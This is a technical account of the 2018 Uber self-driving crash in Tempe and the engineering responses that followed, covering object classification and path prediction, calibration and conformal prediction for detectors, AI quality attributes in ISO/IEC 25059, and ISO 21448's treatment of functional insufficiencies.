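On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo XC90 operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system that used eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over in an emergency.

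The Uber car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was walking from the left side of the road towards the car's lane on the right. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
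| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

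Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the system predicted for the pedestrian stayed out of the car's lane. The system then planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

### How a changing class led to a wrong path

The system predicted an object's path from its *goal* and its *tracking history*. The goal depended on the object's class and location. For example, the system normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the system had already detected the object.

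A tracker needs at least two positions to calculate a velocity. If an object is at *y*₁ at time *t*₁ and at *y*₂ at time *t*₂, its average sideways velocity is

*v* = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Whenever Uber's system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. With only the latest position, it could not calculate a velocity, so it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, even though the sensors had recorded enough positions to reveal her movement. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses one of that road's 4.1-metre-wide lanes in less than three seconds.

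When a class lasted long enough for a new history to form, the system assigned her the wrong goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would stay in that lane, so its predicted path for her passed beside the car. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Correct classification might not have been enough either, because Uber's design gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crossing. The system might still have predicted that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from the observed velocity and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In one passage, NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crossing. But its description of the design suggests that the crossing mattered at the next step, when the system predicted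 her path.

Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for this situation.

The wrong predicted path probably mattered more than the wrong classification. When the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.9 metres per second and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, covering about 26 metres and slowing to 15 metres per second. It would then have needed 15² / (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop, for a total of 42 metres. This rough calculation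 ignores delays in the brakes, but it suggests that the car could have stopped in time if the system had predicted that the "bicycle" was crossing the road.

### The second without braking

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond the two limits. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

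After the second had passed, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and braked only after the impact.

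Removing the delay alone would probably not have reduced the impact speed much. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at between 50 and 55 km/h, by a rough calculation. After the crash, Uber also raised the second limit from 5 to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the speed to about 36 km/h. Predicting earlier that she was crossing would have helped more than either change.

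Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared interference between the radars, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, provided more independent support by repeating the scenario on a track, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

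### Separating the causes

ISO 21448 later distinguished performance insufficiencies, such as a detector's limited ability to recognise objects, from insufficiencies of specification, such as a missing rule for a foreseeable situation. Both kinds contributed to these crashes, as did decisions about braking and the reliance on human supervision.

| Cause | Williston | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of recognition | No recorded detection of the trailer | Unstable classes, never "pedestrian" |
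| Gaps in the specification | No braking function for crossing traffic, and no restriction to suitable roads | No goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk |
| Design choices after recognition | None came into play | Loss of tracking history, delayed and limited braking, Volvo's braking switched off |
| Human supervision | Inattentive driver, with a weak check on his attention | Distracted operator, with little oversight |

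The boundaries between these categories are not exact. The loss of tracking history could also count as a gap in the specification if nobody had specified what should happen when an object's class changed. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. Better training images might have made the classification of Herzberg more stable, but they would not have made the system assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. That required changing the path-prediction rules, which engineers can read and correct much like conventional software.

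Human supervision was a weak safeguard in both cars. The Uber operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that would have prevented the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

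The operator was not solely to blame. People are very poor at watching for rare automation failures, and they tend to become less attentive as the automation improves. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the operator-facing cameras.

### What a search for malfunctions would have found

In Williston, investigators found no problems with the Tesla's steering, brakes, suspension or powertrain that predated the impact. In Tempe, they found no relevant mechanical defects, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures.

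A search that counted every wrong output as a malfunction would have found the system's changing classifications of Herzberg. But such errors are common in a system under development, and the NTSB wrote that Uber should have anticipated them and added further layers of protection. Comparing the system's behavior with its design would not have flagged the lost tracking history or the delayed braking, because both were part of the design.

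Uber's revised system keeps an object's history when its class changes, treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and brakes without the one-second delay even when braking can only make an impact less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stays on. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The simulation tested several changes together, so it does not show which of them would have been enough.

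## Uncertainty and the new quality attributes, from 2017

In Tempe, the Uber system kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, but it predicted her path from only one class at a time. If the system had also passed on how uncertain each class was, the prediction could have allowed for a person crossing the road. Detectors output a confidence score with each class, but in 2017 machine learning researchers found that the scores of modern networks were often too high. In 2019, software engineers began to argue that systems with learned components also need different quality attributes, the properties other than its functions by which people judge a system.

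### Three kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is noise in the data. In thick fog, a camera may record the same grey smudge for a pedestrian as for a post, and training on more foggy images will not separate the two. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about which model is right. If a training set contains only a few cyclists at night, many sets of weights fit it equally well, and more images of cyclists at night would narrow them down. *Ontological uncertainty* concerns things nobody thought of, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers chose the detector's classes.

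Aleatoric uncertainty, which researchers usually call irreducible, is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. A radar might distinguish the pedestrian from the post because the pedestrian moves. It is also easy to see ontological uncertainty where there was none. Uber's own operators knew that people crossed there, although the missing crossing goal in Uber's system looks as if nobody had thought of it.

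### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can estimate some of this uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a simple method in which engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then average their predictions. The networks tend to disagree where the data do not determine the answer.

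Entropy puts a number on this. For a prediction that gives probability *p*ₖ to class *k*, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. For an ensemble of *M* networks with predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M and average prediction *p̄*, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + disagreement.

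The average entropy of the individual networks estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which reflects their disagreement, estimates the epistemic part. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes epistemic uncertainty as low when the networks agree and rising as their predictions spread out, and attributes aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity in the labels.

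Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian.

| Probabilities from the two networks | Total (bits) | Average of single networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Two networks that output 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two that both output 0.5, so the average alone does not distinguish the two cases. When both output 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 suggest instead that the training data did not determine the answer, in which case more data may help.

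The formula has no term for ontological uncertainty. The pair of networks could give 0.95 for an ordinary pedestrian, or for a kind of object that was absent from their training data. Both could misclassify such an object as a pedestrian because they learned from the same images with the same list of classes.

A detector also has to estimate where an object is, and a single network can learn how noisy its estimate is. For each edge of a box, the network outputs a position μ and a variance σ². Engineers then train it with the loss

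(*y* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where *y* is the true position. A large variance makes errors cheaper, but the second term penalises it, so the network cannot simply report large variances everywhere. If errors in foggy images are typically 10 pixels, the loss is smallest when σ is about 10 for those images. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use this method on driving images. They cite earlier work in which the learned variance went up with hidden objects, distance and poor image quality, though the raw values were typically miscalibrated.

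Ries and colleagues prefer aleatoric uncertainty for judging individual predictions, partly because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as engineers add data and improve the model. This is sensible for familiar traffic but seems less convincing for an unfamiliar object, since the network learned its variances from the same training images as everything else.

### Calibration

Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the component is right. Of all detections with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct. In symbols, with *Ŷ* for the predicted class, *Y* for the true class and *P̂* for the score,

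Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1.

With calibrated scores, engineers can derive a threshold from the costs of mistakes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write λ for the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box shows a real object with probability *p*, keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and discarding it has an expected cost of λ*p*. Keeping it is therefore at least as good when

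*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1. This threshold works only if about one in ten boxes with a score of 0.1 contains a real object.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Engineers sort the detections into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of detections:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

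Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects with a score of 0.9, of which 820 are right, and 1,000 with a score of 0.6, of which 580 are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.08 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. The largest gap, 0.08, is the *maximum calibration error*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

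A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores are uninformative. In the example, 1,400 of 2,000 detections are right. If the engineers replaced every score with 0.7, the ECE would fall to zero, but the scores would no longer show which detections to trust. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, therefore also use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Applied to whether each detection is right, it is 0.199 for the original scores and 0.210 for the constant 0.7. Lower is better, so the original scores rate better because they carry information, even though they are slightly miscalibrated.

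A bigger gap for safety is that all of these calculations start from the detections. They leave out any pedestrian for whom the detector outputs no box, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss people.

### Accurate networks with inflated scores

Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of newer networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a 5-layer network from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 4% and 10% across most of the image and text datasets they tried, and 16.53% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

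Guo and colleagues trace much of this miscalibration to the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities became less accurate, overstating how sure it was. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a technique that discourages large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these factors cause miscalibration.

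Later results suggest that the finding may not hold generally. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, notably two that do not use convolutions, the sliding filters used in most earlier image networks. More training data did not explain the difference. Versions of one network initially trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after a simple correction. The design of the network seems to matter more. A carmaker therefore has to measure the calibration of its own detector, and measure it again after each retraining.

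### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found a simple correction called *temperature scaling*. A network computes a raw number called a logit, which a fixed function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before this conversion. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit a set of held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second. A *T* above 1 makes the network less confident. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and on the image datasets overall it did better than more complicated methods.

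Temperature scaling does not correct misidentifications. In the earlier example of five candidate boxes, a road sign had a score of 0.71 as a car or van, and a half-hidden parked car had 0.66. With *T* = 2, those scores become 0.61 and 0.58. The sign still scores higher than the parked car, so no threshold can keep the car and discard the sign.

Neither this method nor ensembles come with a formal guarantee. The method removes average overconfidence on images similar to the held-out ones, but engineers have to check that it has done so.

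### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* works with any network and replaces its single answer with a range or set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the truth with a chosen probability.

Suppose engineers want a range for the left edge of a car in an image. They run the detector on 999 labelled images kept out of training and record how far each predicted edge is from the true one. They sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, say 12 pixels. For a new image, they report the predicted edge plus or minus 12 pixels. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 900 smallest is 90%, so the range contains the true edge at least 90% of the time. In general, with *n* images and a permitted failure rate α, engineers take the error at rank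 (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

To cover all four edges of a box at once with 90% probability, Ries and colleagues give each edge a quarter of the 10% failure allowance, or 2.5%. In the example, that means using the 975th smallest error for each edge. The same approach works for classes. The output might be "car or sign" instead of "car", which would give the braking rule much more information about the object.

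A fixed range of 12 pixels is wider than necessary for a clear view and narrow for a foggy one. Ries and colleagues therefore divide each error by the network's estimate of its noise, σ, before ranking the errors. For each edge in a new image, they multiply the value chosen from the ranking by the network's σ for that edge. If the chosen value is 1.8, an edge with a σ of 3 pixels gets a range of ±5.4 pixels, and one with a σ of 10 gets ±18. On three driving datasets, this improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by up to 19% over fixed ranges, without reducing how often the ranges contained the truth.

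The guarantee is an average over all images. If 90% of images are taken in daytime and the ranges succeed on 94% of those, they can fail on nearly half of the night images and still reach 90% overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of this and adds that the guarantee need not hold under distribution shift. Ranges around boxes also don't protect an object that has no box.

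Engineers can bring missed objects into the guarantee by applying a related method, *conformal risk control*, to the score threshold itself. Write *R̂*(τ) for the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold τ on *n* calibration images. Taylor and colleagues take the highest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R̂*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 calibration images and a limit of α = 20%, the share of missed objects on those images may be at most 19.6%. The 0.4-point margin allows for the limited number of images. For new images from the same source, the expected share of missed objects is then at most 20%. The method does not limit false detections.

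### When the images change

All of these methods use held-out images to adjust or check the scores, but a car will eventually encounter images of a different kind. Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on Hendrycks and Dietterich's artificially corrupted photographs, with 16 types of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the ECE across all of these versions for two standard collections of photographs. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceed.

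| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Temperature scaling helped considerably under mild corruption but much less under severe corruption. Ensembles held up best on both collections, but on a dataset of online advertisements they did slightly worse than a single network, with a median ECE of 0.100 against 0.097. When Ovadia and colleagues showed networks trained on handwritten digits something that was not a digit, most methods gave confident answers, so the scores mostly failed to reveal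 a case close to ontological uncertainty.

Some newer families of networks lose calibration more slowly under distribution shift than older ones. Minderer and colleagues found the decline so slow that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, found that shift can still cause poor calibration. Under moderately heavy artificial cloud, one network had an expected calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The engineers had chosen the temperature on clear images, so the correction did not account for cloud. Ensembles helped, but large errors remained.

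These studies mostly concern classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Taylor and colleagues summarise two studies of detectors, which had mixed results. In artificial fog, a more flexible correction of the scores nearly halved one measure of calibration error, from 18.5 to 10.0, though the detector still placed its boxes less accurately than in clear weather. In the other study, researchers chose a detector's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on another. Only 13.2% of its detections were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects, which checking the detections alone would not have revealed.

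Conformal guarantees can also fail under shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports an experiment with images from 26 domains in which the standard method fell short of its target coverage in a significant number of test environments. A modified version that adapts to the mix of images reached the target in most of them.

Taylor and colleagues tested their limit of 20% missed objects on real driving images. On DAWN, a set of about a thousand traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, a threshold from clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within the limit, but produced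 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

A braking system could do little with a list containing a hundred false detections, and a limit of one missed object in five is already lenient. The work is at an early stage and uses one detector that was not trained for driving, so a carmaker's own detector should do better. Using separate thresholds also requires the car to identify the weather, and the study's attempts to recognise fog from the camera images failed. Still, the results illustrate that conformal methods in general can guarantee a maximum miss rate only by accepting however many false detections that takes.

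### The Software Engineering Institute's priority list

Software engineers approached the same components from the design side. *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* (Pons and Ozkaya, 2019) named security, privacy, data centricity, sustainability and explainability as the five most urgent attributes. Both worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a US Department of Defense-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Ozkaya's slides *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (2021) added monitorability and matched each attribute to design measures.

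| Attribute | What is different with a learned component | Design measure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attackers can change its behaviour through data as well as code | Separate changes to the model from the rest of the system |
| Privacy | Attackers may recover personal information from the model or its training data | Keep data stores apart and confine updates to a few places |
| Data centricity | Performance can fall when the input data change | Design the system around the uncertainty, availability and scale of its data |
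| Sustainability | Data, model and software change at different speeds | Plan for the rate of change and monitor both the model and the system |
| Explainability | People cannot follow how an output came about | Build in ways to observe what the system is doing |
| Monitorability | The component may get worse at a different rate from the rest | Include parts that track changes in the data over time |

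The original list is a position paper's judgement about public services, with examples from healthcare, and is not based on a survey or an experiment. It fits cars imperfectly. Privacy matters for recordings of people in the street but has little to do with whether a car brakes for a road sign. Safety and robustness are not among the five attributes, although Pons and Ozkaya discuss both. Data centricity is arguably more a way of designing a system than a quality to judge it by.

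Sustainability carries over best. Pons and Ozkaya describe a dilemma at the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. A diagnostic program could improve by learning from new patients, but each change might also make it less safe, so each one would need new validation. The agency had approved mostly "locked" algorithms, which do not change in use and always give the same result for the same input. A car's detector with frozen weights is locked in this sense.

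In a 2020 article with the same title as her slides, Ozkaya argued that engineers should keep most of their existing design techniques. Staron, in *Engineering AI systems*, quotes her central claim that what differs is "in essence, the quality attributes for which we need to design and analyze". She supports this by arguing that many supposed differences are matters of degree, since engineers never fully specify or verify conventional systems either, and those systems also have hidden dependencies.

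This view has some merit. Monitoring a component, separating it from its neighbours and limiting the effect of its failures are all old techniques, and a perception function needs them as much as any other part of a car. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of ISO 26262's unit-level techniques do not apply to learned components, but this is compatible with her view, since most of those techniques concern program text rather than system structure. The argument probably goes too far on dependencies, though. Ozkaya's slides recommend separating model changes from the rest of the system, which is hard because of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. A year earlier, Pons and Ozkaya had themselves written that known design tactics were not enough to counter the new security and privacy risks.

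### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC, have a general model of software quality, ISO/IEC 25010. It divides quality into characteristics such as reliability and usability, and each of these into narrower ones. In June 2023 they published an extension for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059 (2023). The following definitions of the additions are slightly simplified from an earlier draft, ISO (2022).

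| Attribute | The degree to which… | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | the system keeps its level of performance under any circumstances | Detection in fog or with a dirty lens |
| Functional adaptability | the system can take in information from data or earlier actions and use it in later predictions | Switching to a different detector at night |
| User controllability | a user can intervene in the system's functioning in time | A driver overriding the steering |
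| Transparency | people with an interest in the system receive appropriate information about it | Published limits of an emergency brake |
| Intervenability | an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm | A test operator stopping the car |

ISO also changed its description of functional correctness, an attribute already in the general model. The draft says that learned components "do not usually provide functional correctness" because people expect a certain error rate from them, so engineers must carefully measure both correct and incorrect results. This treats correctness as a rate, which is quite a concession for a standard on software quality. Another addition, mitigation of societal and ethical risks, concerns the effects of a system in use.

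The definition of robustness refers to performance "under any circumstances", but no detector performs equally well in all of them. Engineers can therefore assess robustness only against a list of circumstances, and the result depends on the list. User controllability is largely unrelated to the *controllability* that engineers rate under ISO 26262. Intervenability depends heavily on whether the operator can act "in time". The Uber operator could take over at any moment, but the system's alert came too late to help her.

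Functional adaptability differs from the other attributes in that more of it is not always better. ISO warns that a system that learns from the results of its actions may reinforce its own earlier mistakes. A car that switches between fixed models also counts as adaptable, even if it does not learn on the road.

According to ISO, a second edition will replace the 2023 text. ISO's members have finished voting on the draft, but it is still under development, so the attributes could change. The European standards body CEN is adopting the same draft as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). CEN's enquiry closed on 12 March 2026, and the listed publication date is July 2027.

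### Information that gets lost between teams

Written attributes help only if the people who build a system tell each other about them. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, also at the Software Engineering Institute, interviewed practitioners about *mismatches*, problems that arise because different people make incorrect assumptions about parts of a system with a learned component. They asked for examples, the consequences and what information would have prevented them. They sorted the missing information into seven categories with 34 attributes and checked these with a survey.

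In Ozkaya's summary, most of the problems were mismatches over test cases and data, including difficulties with monitoring and dependencies between components. Others concerned the computers on which a model ran, and some systems performed poorly because developers had tested the model with different computing resources from those in the finished product. The team turned the results into descriptions that a computer can check, covering, among other things, a model's purpose, its training data and the data it will receive in use.

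Ozkaya's slides do not give the number of people interviewed or surveyed, and interviews are more useful for finding kinds of problems than for counting them. But the problem fits what is known about calibration. Suppose a data scientist adjusts a detector's scores on sharp daytime images and hands the detector over as "calibrated", and a software engineer who doesn't know which images were used sets a threshold for use in all weather. Although both have done their jobs properly, the car will miss more objects in fog than either expects.

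### Better uncertainty or a faster detector

Quality attributes can conflict, and the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 gives performance efficiency, robustness and functional correctness as an example. Ensembles illustrate this conflict. Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks gives most of the benefit of a larger one, but it needs five times the computation and storage of a single network.

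Suppose one network takes 20 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers 30 images a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. One network can process them all. Five networks that take turns on the same processor give a better estimate of where the system might be wrong, but they need 100 milliseconds per image, so they can process only ten images a second. At 25 metres per second, the car then travels 2.5 metres between processed images instead of 0.8.

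To run an ensemble, engineers can buy more processors, which cost money and use power, or use smaller networks, which are probably less accurate. Monte Carlo dropout needs less storage but as many runs as an ensemble has networks. Temperature scaling adds almost no computation but is the least reliable of these methods when conditions change. A sensible choice depends on how the rest of the car uses the uncertainty. If the braking rule receives only a list of objects above a threshold, it doesn't receive most of the information the ensemble adds.

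### Which attributes engineers can measure

Pons and Ozkaya hold that engineers should be able to put a number on every quality attribute. This is realistic for some of them.

| Attribute | Possible measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Rates of missed, false and mistaken detections in each driving scenario | Scenarios missing from the tests |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error, Brier score | Objects for which there is no box |
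| Robustness | Loss of accuracy under listed changes to the image | Changes that nobody listed |
| Performance efficiency | Time, memory and power per image | Whether the answers are right |
| Security | Success rate of known attacks | New attacks |
| Intervenability | Time between a warning and the last moment at which braking would help | Whether the operator is watching |

Calibration is not among the attributes ISO added, though it would fit under functional correctness. Requirements for a detector should specify it separately, because a component can become more accurate while its confidence scores become less well calibrated, as Guo and colleagues observed.

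Functional adaptability is harder to measure, since ISO says that its consequences do not fit on a straight scale from bad to good. Explainability has no agreed measure either. For transparency, an assessor can check whether a manufacturer has published a system's limits, but a system can score well on this even if hardly anyone sees the information, as with the road restrictions in Tesla's manual.

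## How ISO 21448 treats a misidentified object, 2019 to 2022

ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from *functional insufficiencies*, which are insufficiencies of specification or performance. Both kinds played a part in the Williston and Tempe crashes.

The same detector can have both kinds of insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, classify a specified detection range that is too short for the roads in question as an insufficiency of specification, and a detector's failure to find enough of the obstacles as a performance insufficiency.

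A shortcoming counts as an insufficiency only if some condition on the road can make it lead to hazardous behaviour. Until engineers have established this, ISO calls it a *potential* insufficiency. A detector that confuses two makes of van has a technical limit, but probably not one that matters for SOTIF.

In ISO 21448, as in ISO 26262, a risk is "unreasonable" if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition includes no numerical target, so the carmaker has to choose an acceptance criterion and defend it.

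### What the standard covers

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need a correct picture of the situation and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. The main examples are emergency braking and driving automation at levels 1 to 5. The standard also covers remote operators whose decisions can cause a hazard.

Several standards can apply to one misread sign, depending on the cause.

| Why the car misreads the sign | Standard |
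|---|---|
| Low sun dazzles a camera that works properly | ISO 21448 |
| A damaged connector corrupts the picture | ISO 26262 |
| An attacker alters the sign to mislead cars | ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity |

A deliberate attack is the hardest case to classify. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but its overview of related standards describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities", and an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without breaking into anything. If a vandal put the same sticker there without thinking of cars, it would be part of the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO 21448 covers. The camera would record the same picture in both cases, and training the detector on defaced signs might help with both, so a carmaker's safety and security teams would benefit from sharing such examples.

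The standard also leaves out *feature abuse*, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to defeat a check for hands on the wheel. The standard does cover foreseeable misuse, such as not paying attention.

### From a road sign to a collision

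In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, but ISO does not specify why. The table adds an invented cause and shows each step of the example in the standard's cause-and-effect model. It also shows the steps for a missed pedestrian.

| Step | Road sign | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition: the circumstances that start the chain | A large sign on a bend, in low sun | A person in a dark coat, at night in rain |
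| Performance insufficiency: the limit they activate | The detector confuses some signs with vehicles | The detector gives dark figures low scores |
| Output insufficiency: the inadequate output of one element | A "car" in the list of objects | No pedestrian in the list |
| Hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle | It brakes hard without need | It does not brake |
| Hazard: the potential source of harm | A possible collision from behind | A possible collision with the pedestrian |
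| Harm | The driver behind is injured | The pedestrian is injured |

The triggering condition is whatever makes this sign look like a vehicle, since the car passes most signs without braking. For the missed pedestrian, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include the person in the triggering condition, together with anything that makes the person hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the situation allows it and nobody brings it under control. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes for the sign at 6 m/s² for two seconds. It loses 12 metres per second. If the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the lost speed multiplied by the delay:

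12 × 1.5 = 18 metres.

A driver following 30 metres behind is startled, while one 15 metres behind hits the car unless they react faster or brake harder. The same braking harms nobody if the road is empty.

The danger to the pedestrian depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the brakes can deliver 7 m/s². The car needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop, so it can travel another 26 metres before it has to brake. That takes about 1.9 seconds, or 55 camera images at 30 a second. A single missed detection therefore does no harm, but braking alone cannot prevent a collision if the car fails to detect the pedestrian in sixty successive images.

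Czarnecki and Kuwajima criticise ISO's model because it has no concept for sequences of errors. They propose that engineers specify *hazardous error patterns*, such as a limit on the total time a detector may miss an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. They add that the standard suggests analysing a system's architecture for insufficiencies but offers no concrete method. Both criticisms seem fair, particularly for learned detectors, whose errors in successive images tend to be correlated.

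### Moving the threshold

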